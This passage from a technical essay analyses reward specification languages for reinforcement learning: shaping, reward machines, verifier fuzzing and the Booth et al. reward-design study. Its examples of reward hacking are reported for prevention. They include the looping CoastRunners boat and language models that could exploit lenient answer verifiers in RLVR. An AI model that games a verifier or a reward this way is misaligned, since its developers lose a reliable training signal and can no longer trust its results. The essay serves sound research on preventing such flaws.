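The end of the episode matters more. The code replaces the final reward with −100 if the craft crashes or leaves the screen, and with +100 if it comes to rest. No shaping applies on that step, which is the remedy Grześ found insufficient. Without discounting, the shaping rewards therefore sum to the potential just before the end minus the starting potential. A craft at rest on the pad with both legs down has a potential of 20, compared with −30 at the same height halfway to the edge of the screen, so landing on the pad earns 50 more.

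Those 50 points are the craft's only reward for choosing the pad, because it earns the +100 for coming to rest anywhere. If the code followed the theorem exactly, the best policy would be to land wherever it took the least fuel. The `shaping` variable therefore contains part of the true reward. To make the shaping safe, the designer would first have to reward accuracy explicitly, for example by reducing the landing bonus with distance from the pad.

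The version history in *Lunar Lander*, Gymnasium's documentation for the maintained version, lists no change to the reward since Gym's version 2, so the current code probably has the same properties. Those properties are not clear from the documentation's statement that the reward "is increased/decreased the closer/further the lander is to the landing pad", which could mean rewarding the lander for being close or for getting closer.

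### A block that accepts only a potential

A restricted language can give shaping its own block and let the designer write nothing there except a potential. In the notation used for endings, the docking task would become:

```
discount 0.99

true reward
  step                                 pays -0.1
  success docked   when d < 0.05 m     pays 10
  failure crashed  when contact        pays -11
  timeout          after 200 steps     cutoff

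shaping
  potential  -2.0 per m * d
```

The compiler generates $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ using the declared discount factor and sets the potential to zero when the robot docks or crashes. The designer can't write a clipped progress reward in the shaping block, because the block has no access to the change in distance. The range check also confirms that the potential is bounded, as the theorem assumes. With $d$ between 0 and 10 metres, $\Phi$ lies between −20 and 0.

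The training program must also use the declared discount factor. If a programmer raises it to 0.995 in training but the compiled shaping still uses 0.99, the reward contains an extra term of $-0.005\,\Phi(s')$, or 0.05 per step at 5 metres from the dock. The simplest protection is to have the training program read the discount factor from the specification.

The block also makes it easy to follow Knox and colleagues' recommendation that researchers define the true reward separately and report both the true return and the shaped return. The compiled environment can record both returns automatically, so readers could compare them, which they can't do with most of the driving papers.

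Rewriting a term as a potential changes how strongly it guides the agent. The docking reward's heading term subtracts 0.1 on every step that the robot faces 1 radian away from the dock, or 5 points over 50 steps. With a potential of $-0.1\,|\theta|$, the robot would receive about 0.1 in total for turning to face the dock, so the designer would need a much larger weight to get a noticeable effect. The effort term can't become a potential of this kind because it depends on the motor commands rather than on the state. Jenner and colleagues list later extensions of the theorem to potentials that depend on the action or the time step, which a language could support with additional rules.

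### Testing a handwritten shaping term

A language could instead let designers write shaping terms as formulas and test whether a suitable potential exists. This would suit existing code better because designers wouldn't have to rewrite terms that are already safe.

For a finite set of states, the test is a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the potentials, one for each state, and each possible transition gives one equation,

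$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = F(s, a, s').$$

Suppose that the robot can only be 1 metre from the dock ("far") or 0.5 metres from it ("near"), and on each step it stays or moves to the other position. The three versions of the progress term pay:

| Transition | Clipped | Unclipped, without $\gamma$ | With $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| far to far | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| far to near | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
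| near to far | 0 | −1 | −0.98 |
| near to near | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

In the clipped version, the reward for staying far is 0, so $0.99\,\Phi(\text{far}) - \Phi(\text{far}) = 0$ and $\Phi(\text{far})$ must be 0. Likewise, $\Phi(\text{near})$ must be 0. The reward for moving from far to near would then have to be 0, but it is 1, so no potential produces these rewards and the checker rejects the term. It rejects the second version for the same reason. The third version has the solution $\Phi(\text{far}) = -2$ and $\Phi(\text{near}) = -1$, which is the potential $-2d$.

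The equations also enforce Grześ's rule if the checker models the end of an episode as a state that leads only to itself and gives no reward. The equation for that transition forces that state's potential to be zero.

A test from Jenner and colleagues could explain to a designer why a term failed. It compares pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. With the clipped term, staying far for two steps yields 0, but moving near and back yields 1. The checker can show the designer these two routes. With the safe version, both routes yield 0.0398 after discounting. If any two moves from the same state can lead back to a common state one step later, passing this test proves that the term is safe. Otherwise, passing is not proof, and the checker has to solve the equations.

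A rejection means that the term changes the best policy for some true reward and some environment with the same possible transitions. The term may still be harmless in the designer's own task. The checker may also reject a term that is safe in practice if the list of possible transitions includes some that never occur.

Distances and angles take infinitely many values, so the checker can't write one equation for each state. If the robot is able to stand still, though, the checker can work out what the potential would have to be. Standing still in state $s$ must pay $-(1-\gamma)\Phi(s)$, so

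$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{F(s, s)}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The clipped term is 0 when the agent stands still, so its potential would have to be 0 everywhere. That is impossible because the term is 0.2 when the agent moves 0.1 metres closer. For $2d - 1.98\,d'$, standing still gives $0.02\,d$, so $\Phi = -2d$. The checker then uses a solver to search for allowed values of $d$ and $d'$ at which the term differs from $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.

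The question is decidable if the formula contains only addition, multiplication by constants, `min`, `max`, absolute values and comparisons between such expressions. The solver splits each `max` into two cases, here $d' \le d$ and $d' > d$, and each case is a set of linear inequalities. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles with every `max`, so ten would give 1,024 cases. The solver may fail to reach an answer for formulas with sines or exponentials, and Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for arbitrary Python.

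| Flaw | Block for potentials only | Test of a handwritten term |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for progress but no charge for moving away | Unwritable | Rejected |
| Missing discount factor | Unwritable | Rejected |
| Non-zero potential at a declared ending | Unwritable | Rejected |
| Guidance written as true reward | Undetected | Undetected |

The first three verdicts assume that the designer marked the term as shaping. The original docking code does not mark its progress term this way, so by the strict standard the term is caught only if the designer declares it as shaping.

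### Guidance written as true reward

A designer can copy the clipped progress reward into the true-reward block. The copied term has valid units and range, and the theorem preserves whichever policy is best under the true reward, even if that policy is to drive back and forth. The checker cannot detect that the designer cares about docking rather than progress.

Even people may disagree about whether a term is true reward or shaping. Knox and colleagues note that the boundary is unclear when nobody has stated the real objective, as in driving. They quote two standard textbooks, whose advice amounts to rewarding outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. That rule is enough to classify the docking bonus and the progress reward, but the clearance term could be either. If a near miss frightens people or raises the risk of damage, staying away from obstacles is an outcome worth rewarding. If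 the designer only wants to prevent crashes, which already have a penalty, the term is shaping.

A program could help by flagging suspicious terms in the true-reward block, such as a term that compares the old and new values of the same input, which often measures progress. But it would also flag a term that compares two energy meter readings, where the difference is what the designer wants to penalize, so a person would still have to decide whether each flagged term belongs in the block.

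### Reasons to let shaping change the best policy

A policy-preserving term can't fix an incomplete true reward, and many rewards for walking robots are incomplete. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison of shaping methods for humanoid walking, contrasts two ways of using the same measure $\Phi$. Direct shaping adds $\Phi$ to the reward at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards improvements in $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ measures how upright the robot is and the true reward covers only speed, direct shaping can make an upright walk better than an equally fast crouched one, whereas potential-based shaping leaves them tied. A designer who cares about posture could more transparently include it in the true reward, but would have to choose its weight as carefully as any other part of the task.

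The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which training often doesn't reach. A designer might reasonably accept a reward with a slightly worse optimum if it lets the agent learn to walk at all. But Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and that the designer may notice only the faster learning.

Nor does the guarantee mean that the agent will learn faster. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out that a badly chosen potential can waste exploration and slow down learning, although it leaves the best policy alone. Even adding a constant to the potential can make a difference. Here are the combined rewards for two potentials, with the original collision penalty of 5, counting only the time, collision, docking and shaping terms:

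| Potential | Docking from 10 cm away | Crashing 5 m from the dock |
|---|---|---|
| $-2d$ | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| $20 - 2d$ | −9.9 | −15.1 |

Both potentials are zero at the end of the episode, so neither changes the best policy. But a neural network's value estimates usually start near zero. With the first potential, an untrained robot may initially favor crashing, because it hasn't yet learned that it would collect the same shaping reward by staying alive. With the second, its first successful docking looks like a mistake. The theorem ensures that correct value estimates would remove both errors, but it doesn't limit how long the network takes to learn those estimates.

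In deep learning, some researchers have converted curiosity bonuses, which pay an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, into potential-based form. This stopped agents from exploiting the bonus but sped up training only in certain cases. Potential-based shaping is therefore easier to justify as a way to prevent this kind of flaw than as a way to speed up training.

A language could accommodate both views by adding a third block for guidance that may change the best policy, with a required end date:

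```
guidance until 2 million steps
  pays 0.5 * upright
```

After that point, only the true reward and the potential-based shaping remain. The robot might keep its upright walk, or gradually lose it if crouching is faster. If the robot loses it, the designer learns that posture belongs in the true reward.

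## Finite-state and temporal-logic rewards: repeated payment and contradictory goals

The clipped progress term rewards the docking robot every time it drives back toward the dock, however often it has driven away. A reward for events can have the same flaw, for instance if it is given for hitting a target that keeps reappearing. When the reward is a reward machine, a program can search a finite graph for such loops.

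Temporal logic over finite traces allows the same kind of search. A trace is the sequence of events in one episode. A program can translate any formula in this logic into a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that reward machines also cover this logic and regular expressions.

### Four questions that a search can answer

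| Question | What the program looks for |
|---|---|
| Can any behaviour satisfy the specification? | a path from the start to an accepting state |
| Do two specifications agree? | a sequence of events on which their outputs differ |
| Is a clause redundant? | a behaviour that satisfies the other clauses but violates this one |
| Can the agent collect a payment repeatedly? | a reachable cycle whose rewards add up to more than zero |

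Each search covers a finite number of states, so it always ends with a correct answer. It may take a long time, because in the worst case the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Short handwritten specifications rarely come near that limit.

Contradictory goals show what the search needs from the designer. Suppose that the office robot has to collect both coffee and mail, and two people each add a rule about the order:

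```
not coffee until mail
not mail until coffee
```

The rules look incompatible, but the checker finds a behaviour that satisfies both, which is to pick up the coffee and the mail in the same step. The combined machine is

```
start: coffee and mail      -> done
start: only one of them     -> failed
otherwise stay
```

The designer knows that the coffee and the mail are in different rooms, but the checker doesn't have that information. If the designer declares that the two events never coincide, the transition to `done` disappears and the checker reports that nothing can satisfy the rules. The example behaviour makes the missing fact easy to notice, which helps because people often misread formulas.

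To compare two reward machines, the program feeds both the same events and records each pair of states they reach. Machines with $m$ and $n$ states have at most $mn$ such pairs. Suppose a colleague rewrites the reward machine for the coffee task so that the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office even if it hits a decoration at the same time. The program finds the shortest sequence of events for which the two machines give different rewards, which is coffee followed by office and decoration together.

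That difference doesn't matter if no office contains a decoration, so *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) compares machines within a known environment. It shows that histories of $|S|u^2$ steps are enough to learn a machine with at most $u$ states in an environment with $|S|$ states, because longer histories add no information. For 100 environment states and four machine states, that is 1,600 steps.

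Redundant clauses are harmless in a plain logical specification. If the robot must eventually reach the office and must never step on a decoration, adding `not decoration until office` changes nothing. But if each formula has its own reward weight, the redundant one rewards the robot a second time for the same behaviour. The checker would detect the redundancy in Knox and colleagues' example, a collision penalty alongside a repair penalty, only if the designer declared that every collision leads to a repair.

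### Finding a loop that pays

Here is an invented reward machine for a boat race:

```
start in racing

racing: finish  -> end,     pay 5
racing: target  -> racing,  pay 1
otherwise stay,             pay 0
```

The program first discards any state the boat can't reach, then looks for cycles among the rest. The state `racing` has two transitions back to itself. Waiting gives a reward of 0, but hitting a target gives 1, so the program reports the target-hitting transition as a cycle with positive reward.

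A larger machine can have too many cycles to list, so the program can instead treat each reward as a negative distance and run Bellman–Ford, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A cycle with positive total reward then appears as a route that gets shorter with every lap. The running time grows with the number of states times the number of transitions, which is small for any machine a person would write.

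Whether the loop is worth more than finishing depends on the discount factor and on how long a lap takes. Suppose that the boat can hit a target now and again every 20 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth

$$1 + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{40} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^{20}} \approx 5.49,$$

while finishing now pays 5. Even a single extra lap is profitable, because hitting the target and finishing 20 steps later is worth $1 + 0.818 \times 5 = 5.09$. After that lap the boat faces the same choice again, so the best policy never finishes. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loop is worth only 1.56 and the boat should finish at once. With 0.999, it is worth about 50.

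Toro Icarte and colleagues give an algorithm that can do this calculation. It starts every machine state at a value of zero, then repeatedly replaces each value with the best sum of reward and discounted next-state value. They use the results as potentials for reward shaping, but a checker could use them to measure how much reward a loop yields. The method also detects a loop that gives a reward of 1 and later subtracts 1, which discounting makes worth repeating even though the total is zero.

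The algorithm works on simple reward machines, which output plain numbers, and assumes that the agent can trigger any event at any step. It would therefore calculate the value of the target loop as 100, as if the boat hit a target on every step. To get 5.49, the designer has to declare that a target takes 20 steps to reappear, and the compiler can then add 19 waiting states to represent the delay. Without that declaration, the checker requires a finishing reward of at least 100, which is safe but may be far larger than necessary.

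Some tasks should reward an agent each time it repeats a cycle. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, a simulated cheetah receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and has 1,000 steps to run as many laps as it can. Their best method completed nine laps on average. A language that rejected every cycle with a positive reward would reject this task's reward, so it should let the designer mark a reward as `repeatable`. The cheetah also receives a small penalty for the forces it applies. This penalty depends on more than the events, so the checker would need to know its range before it could add up the reward over a cycle.

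Another approach is to forbid the looping behaviour. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) writes constraints as regular expressions and runs them as finite-state machines alongside the agent. Its "no-dithering" constraint matches the moves left, right, left, right, or the reverse. The training program can penalize each match, or look one step ahead and replace an action that would complete the pattern. This would stop a robot from rocking back and forth on alternate steps, but it would not stop the docking robot from driving five steps away and five steps back, because the forbidden sequence never occurs. The two-dimensional version covers only moves that return the agent to its starting point within four steps, so a boat could still travel in wider circles.

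### OpenAI's circling boat

The best-known loop that earns reward repeatedly comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player finished the race.

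The trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher than human players on average.

If a designer had written this as a reward for each `target` event, the checker would have reported the loop without needing information about whether targets reappear. But it would give the same warning for a course where every target disappeared permanently after one hit. A designer who believed the course worked this way might mark the reward `repeatable` just to remove the warning. To specify that each target can be hit only once, the designer would need a separate event for each target and a record of which ones the boat has hit. For 20 targets that can be hit in any order, that record requires over a million machine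 states.

Checkpoints in a fixed order need only one state each:

```
start in c0

c0: checkpoint1  -> c1,   pay 1
c1: checkpoint2  -> c2,   pay 1
c2: finish       -> end,  pay 5
otherwise stay,           pay 0
```

The only cycles in this machine are waiting, which gives no reward, and the total reward can't exceed 7. Circling in the lagoon would therefore have added no reward after the first pass through any checkpoint there. The boat might still have caught fire or rammed its competitors on the way to the finish, because the machine doesn't penalise either.

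However, to write this machine, the designer would first have to realise that a high score didn't require finishing the race. OpenAI took the score from the game as a number and didn't itself choose to reward hitting targets. A general reward machine can output that number from a single state, which leaves the checker no events to search, so it would miss the loop. If the language also required the designer to declare finishing as a success with its own reward, the check on endings would have rejected the specification, even without information about how the score rises, because finishing gave no reward and continuing could give some.

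OpenAI proposed remedies that rely less on the designer's foresight, including learning from human demonstrations. It also suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have stopped the circling.

### Graders of language-model answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers questions and a program called a verifier determines which answers earn a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, distinguishes three kinds of verifier. Answer checkers compare the final answer with a reference, execution-based checkers run the response (for example, by testing a program), and model-based verifiers use another language model to judge it. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. A false positive can act like a loop that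 gives reward repeatedly, because a model that discovers one can exploit it on question after question.

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested verifiers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote a buggy verifier and a strict one for each of three tasks: simple arithmetic, calls to software tools in JSON format, and short Python functions. A generator produced answers with known faults, such as a correct number followed by a different final answer, and both verifiers graded each one. The test was repeated with ten random seeds.

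| Task | Wrong answers per seed | Accepted by the buggy verifier | Most effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | requiring a marked final answer |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | checking the values of the arguments |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | checking returned values instead of printed text |

The strict verifiers accepted none of the wrong answers. Some fixes made no difference on these cases. For instance, rejecting contradictory final answers caught no arithmetic errors that requiring a marker had not already caught.

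These percentages don't estimate how often real verifiers fail, because Ray inserted the bugs himself and designed the answers to trigger them. His test of existing software is better evidence of that. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong arithmetic answers. All ten mentioned the right number in passing but didn't present it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is a bug depends on the format the designer intended. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it failed to parse 24 of the 100, compared with 10 for math-verify. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls only because it couldn't parse any of them.

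Ray also measured how easily a search finds the bugs. In 94 of 100 trials, a program that tried answers from a fixed pool needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that the buggy arithmetic verifier accepted. When a simple optimiser kept and varied the answers that earned rewards, the average reward rose to 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of them. He didn't train a language model, so how quickly one would find these bugs is unknown.

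### Comparing answer formats exactly

Ray's method samples the differences between two verifiers. If both verifiers check only whether the answer matches a regular expression, a program can compute the differences exactly. Suppose that the right answer is 42:

```
loose:   any text that contains "42"
strict:  any text that ends with "Final answer: 42"
```

The program turns each format into a finite-state machine that reads the answer one character at a time. The loose machine needs 3 states and the strict one 17, so running them in parallel produces at most 51 pairs of states. The program searches for a path to a pair in which one machine accepts and the other rejects. The shortest text that only one machine accepts is `42`, which has the right number but no marker. Longer ones include `420`, a wrong answer that the loose verifier would reward. The program can describe all such texts with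 another regular expression, and if there are none, it has proved that the formats are identical.

No algorithm can decide equivalence for all pairs of general programs, by Rice's theorem. Sampling can prove that two verifiers differ, because one disagreement is enough, but it can't prove that they are equivalent, however many samples agree. Ray therefore claims zero false-positive rates only for the cases he generated.

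Many useful verifiers are not regular. One that accepts every fraction equal to one half, such as 17/34, has to compare a numerator and a denominator of any length, which a finite-state machine can't do. Limiting the number of digits makes the verifier regular, although the machine may be very large. No finite-state machine can replace a verifier that runs the model's code.

An exact comparison also doesn't show which format is right. A designer who has written the strict format could use it as the verifier. The comparison is more useful when someone replaces an old verifier or when two people write the format independently. By the standard for prevention, a loose format is therefore caught if declared.

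### Decidability lost by adding memory

Several newer languages add memory to finite-state machines so that the machines can count without limit. Each addition makes some of the four questions harder or impossible to answer.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reward machine a single stack, a memory in which it can read only the most recent item. The machine can then check, for example, that a robot closes any number of doors in the reverse of the order in which it opened them. An algorithm can still decide whether one such machine can reach its goal, but no algorithm can decide in general whether any behaviour satisfies two of them. The language can therefore no longer check in general for contradictory goals.

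Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) add counters instead in *Counting Reward Automata*. Their example task is to observe the letter A some number of times, then B, then C exactly as many times as A. As they point out, two counters are enough to simulate any computer program. Deciding whether such a machine ever gives a reward is therefore as hard as the halting problem.

A time limit restores decidability. Bester and colleagues fix the maximum length of an episode, so no counter can exceed that length times the largest amount it can rise in one step. With 200 steps and two counters that rise by at most 1 per step, each machine state has about 40,000 combinations of counter values, which a program can search easily. The designer can therefore use counters and still get a complete check, as long as the specification includes the time limit.

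The Runtime Monitoring Language that Donnelly and colleagues use can also store values in named variables. In one of their tasks, the correct next letter depends on whether the agent has seen A at least $M$ times. A reward machine or a counting automaton needs about $M$ branches to express this, while their specification stays the same length for any $M$. In another experiment, the agent reads a number from the grid and must then observe a letter that many times. Their agents learned the task for every number from 1 to 10. Agents with counting automata failed above 3, because the researchers had built those automata only for numbers up to 3. The experiment therefore shows that variables save writing, but it leaves open whether counting automata built for larger numbers would also work.

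Allowing infinitely many states can complicate learning as well as checking, because standard tabular algorithms may not converge. Donnelly and colleagues leave open which questions about their specifications are decidable, but their experiments needed only finitely many states. For such tasks, a compiler could expand the short specification into an ordinary reward machine and check the machine.

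Deadlines in continuous time cause a different problem. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) adds clocks to translate a logic that can express requirements such as "within 5 seconds". It aims for a lower-bound guarantee instead of exact equivalence between the machine and the formula. A checker that examined the machine would therefore be checking something slightly different from what the designer wrote.

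### Sparse rewards and quantitative monitors

A specification that is either true or false gives the agent little to learn from. In the basic construction, the machine gives a reward only when it reaches an accepting state, so a robot that never happens to dock receives none.

Adalat and Belardinelli address this with their degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In 12 environments, they compared the true-or-false reward, the quantitative version and the environment's usual handwritten reward, measuring task completion with a score hidden from the agent. In Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing upward, completion rose from 5% with the true-or-false reward to 95% with the quantitative one. The quantitative reward did better than the true-or-false one in 11 environments, though in some by less than a percentage point, and slightly worse in Frozen Lake, a small grid world (59% against 62%).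 The handwritten rewards beat both in nine environments, so designers who use the logic still lose some performance.

The quantitative version also weakens the search for cycles that yield reward, because it stores intermediate results as real numbers outside the machine's finite states. It can even introduce repeated rewards. For an "eventually" formula, the monitor stores the highest value so far and gives it as the reward on every step. If the docking robot once gets close enough for a value of 0.9, it can collect 0.9 per step from then on, wherever it goes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, those rewards are worth 90. If docking ends the episode after a single reward of 1, the robot does better by stopping just short of the dock. A search of the states would miss this flaw, but the check on endings would catch it because it needs only the range of the reward.

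### Specifications that no algorithm can be sure to learn

A specification can pass every check and still be impossible to learn with a guarantee. Formulas in ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL) describe infinite sequences. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a policy that is probably close to the best one after a finite number of interactions, unless a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. "Eventually reach the goal" doesn't qualify, because an agent that hasn't reached the goal after any fixed number of steps may still reach it later.

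The explanation uses two environments. In each, the agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability $p$, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action can lead to the goal and which to the dead end.

If $p$ is one in a million, an agent that tries 100,000 actions has less than a 10% chance of ever leaving the starting state. If it doesn't leave, it can only guess which action to repeat. The right action, repeated forever, reaches the goal with certainty, and a wrong one never does. More attempts would help for this value of $p$, but $p$ is unknown, and for any fixed number of attempts it could be so small that the agent would probably still not leave.

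Discounting avoids the problem by shrinking the value of distant success. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching the distant goal is worth only about 0.0001 at the start, so a wrong guess barely changes the discounted return. However, the agent no longer maximises its chance of eventually succeeding. A known time limit also avoids the problem. If the docking task ends after 200 steps, every formula about it is known to be true or false by then, so it belongs to the learnable class.

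Later work has only partly closed this gap. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026), guarantees of this kind for general formulas still depend on facts about the environment that a designer seldom knows, such as its smallest transition probability. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) proves near-optimal bounds on the number of samples for one restricted class of tasks, in which the agent must keep returning to certain states under a constraint. It leaves the broader class to future work.

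## Flaws that no language restriction addresses

In the repaired docking specification, one line rewards the robot for reaching the dock:

```
success docked   when d < 0.05 m     pays 10
```

The distance has a unit, the payment is bounded, the robot can measure the input, and the line declares which kind of ending it is. But a robot that stops 4 centimetres short of the charging contacts earns the full 10 and still runs out of power. The episode ends as soon as the robot is within 5 centimetres, so training never covers the last stretch. A better line would read the charging current:

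```
success docked   when current > 0.5 A     pays 10
```

A checker accepts both lines, and no improvement to the checker would change that. Suppose two designers submit the first line. One has a wireless pad that charges the robot from up to 5 centimetres away, and the other has a dock with a plug. Their specifications and compulsory declarations are identical, so the checker must give both the same answer. Accepting the line would miss the second designer's flaw, while rejecting it would block a reward that is correct for the first designer, which doesn't count as prevention. The second designer could separate the two cases by declaring that success requires charging, but a designer who had thought of that would probably have written the second line instead.

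### Wrong proxies, missing considerations, wrong weights and wrong scope

The same argument applies to any flaw that depends on what the designer wanted. Such flaws fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Example in the docking task | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proxy | Distance stands in for an electrical connection | Read the charging current |
| Missing consideration | The robot may block a doorway on its way, at no cost | Add a penalty for blocking doorways |
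| Wrong weight | The original charge for a collision is only half the docking bonus | Work out what a collision costs |
| Wrong scope | The reward stops at arrival, so a robot that rolls off the contacts a second later loses nothing | Extend the task until the battery is full |

A single mistake can fit more than one row. The game score in CoastRunners was a poor proxy for finishing the race, and OpenAI's benchmark also had no penalty for ramming other boats.

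The four kinds of flaw differ in how visible they are in the specification. A wrong weight appears as a number that a reader who knows what repairs cost can question. A wrong proxy is also visible, because the word `docked` appears next to a condition that mentions only distance. A wrong scope may show up in the declared endings. A missing consideration doesn't appear at all, so a reviewer has to think of doorways without help from the specification.

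Repairing a proxy usually produces another proxy, though a better one. For example, a current above 0.5 amperes could flow into a damaged battery without charging it, but a designer who measured the battery's charge instead would still depend on the accuracy of that measurement. The designer can reasonably stop refining the proxy when its remaining difference from the goal no longer matters.

### Four numbers for a gridworld

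In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment that comes close to testing extreme language restriction. They asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Food lies in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps. The instructions said plainly that the goal was to eat as much as possible.

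The participants specified the reward as four numbers rather than as code, with one number for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty. They also chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the discount factor. This format rules out unit errors, unbounded terms, privileged reads and undefined variables. A correct reward is also easy to write, since it only has to assign 1 to the two states in which the agent isn't hungry and 0 to the other two. Every available algorithm could learn from that reward.

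Even so, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. To test the rewards, the researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward and discount factor, then compared how often the resulting agent was fed with the result for the correct reward, for different positions of the food and water. 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

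One participant submitted these four numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. Compared with that, a trip to the food gains 0.5 for each step on which the agent is fed and not thirsty. It loses 0.55 for each step on which the agent is both hungry and thirsty, mostly on the way back. The distance between food and water in this participant's version of the grid ranged from 3 to 9 steps. If an agent that drinks continually never gets thirsty, the averages without discounting are roughly:

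| Distance to food | Steps fed and not thirsty, per trip | Steps hungry and thirsty, per trip | Gain over staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 6.6 | 3.0 | +1.6 |
| 9 steps | 3.5 | 6.7 | −2.0 |

On the longer route, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that the reward worked for adjacent corners but not for opposite ones.

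The same participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would rather collect it at the water than look for food. The participant's submitted code still gives a positive reward for that state.

A simple check on the order of the four numbers would not have caught the mistake. In their own experiments, Booth and colleagues excluded reward functions that give at least as much reward for being hungry and not thirsty as for either fed state. This reward function passes that test because it gives more for being fed and not thirsty. A search for loops that give reward repeatedly would flag the endless drinking, but it would also flag eating, which the agent is supposed to repeat. Having to mark a hungry state as `repeatable` might have made some participants reconsider.

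Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by ranking how good each state was. One gave the best state 1 and the worst −1, with "not thirsty" above "not hungry" in between. The best policy for that reward was to drink forever. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues consider this oversight the main cause of the invalid rewards. A compiler could help by printing the total reward for staying in each state for a whole episode. For the reward in the table, it would print 100 for staying hungry beside the water. No study seems to have tested whether designers would act on these totals.

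The format that produced the 53% failure rate did not separate shaping from the true reward, a restriction that might have helped, so the figure does not apply to restricted languages in general. All but one of the participants used shaping, although the task didn't require it, and they had to mix it with the true reward in the same four numbers. In a language with separate blocks, they would first have written the true reward, which the instructions nearly spelled out, and could then have rewarded quenching thirst through a potential. Booth and colleagues recommend a similar separation. They also suggest that reward machines might help people write correct rewards, but they did not test this.

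The participants were also not all experienced designers. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates, and they could qualify by having passed an in-depth course on the subject. They had about an hour. On the other hand, real tasks involve far more than four numbers and rarely have such a clear goal.

The errors were detectable because the goal was clear, so the researchers could count the steps on which the agent was fed and compare that count with the best possible one. They acknowledge that their method would not readily apply where the true measure of success is difficult to state. The docking designer has this difficulty until someone decides that success means charging.

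### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

Most designers look for such mistakes by training an agent and watching it. Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 had refined their most recent reward by trial and error, and 18 had judged it by watching the agent after training. Seven had seen the agent exploit a loophole and changed the reward to close it, so the practice catches some flaws that a restricted language can't.

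But each trial tests a reward together with a particular algorithm and its settings. The designer may end up with a reward that suits those settings and little else, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They trained agents on 5,196 different sets of four reward values and ranked the sets by how often the agents were fed during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. One set gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Its agents were fed on roughly 94,000 steps of training at a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99.

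The same problem appeared among the participants. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier abandoned a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a generous definition of overfitting, since doing worse with a single algorithm is enough. When the researchers instead averaged the results over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted.

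One participant's discarded reward led to about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks, while the final reward led to about 1,000. The four numbers in the discarded reward ranged from −0.1 to 1, and those in the final reward ranged from −5 to 100. A range check would have made this change of scale obvious, and a compiler could have rescaled the numbers. However, the participant also changed the ratios between the numbers, so the scale may not explain the whole difference.

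A static check can't identify an overfitted reward, because the same text works with one algorithm and fails with another. The specification can at least record the algorithm and discount factor the designer tested the reward with, so that a later user knows to retest it after changing either.

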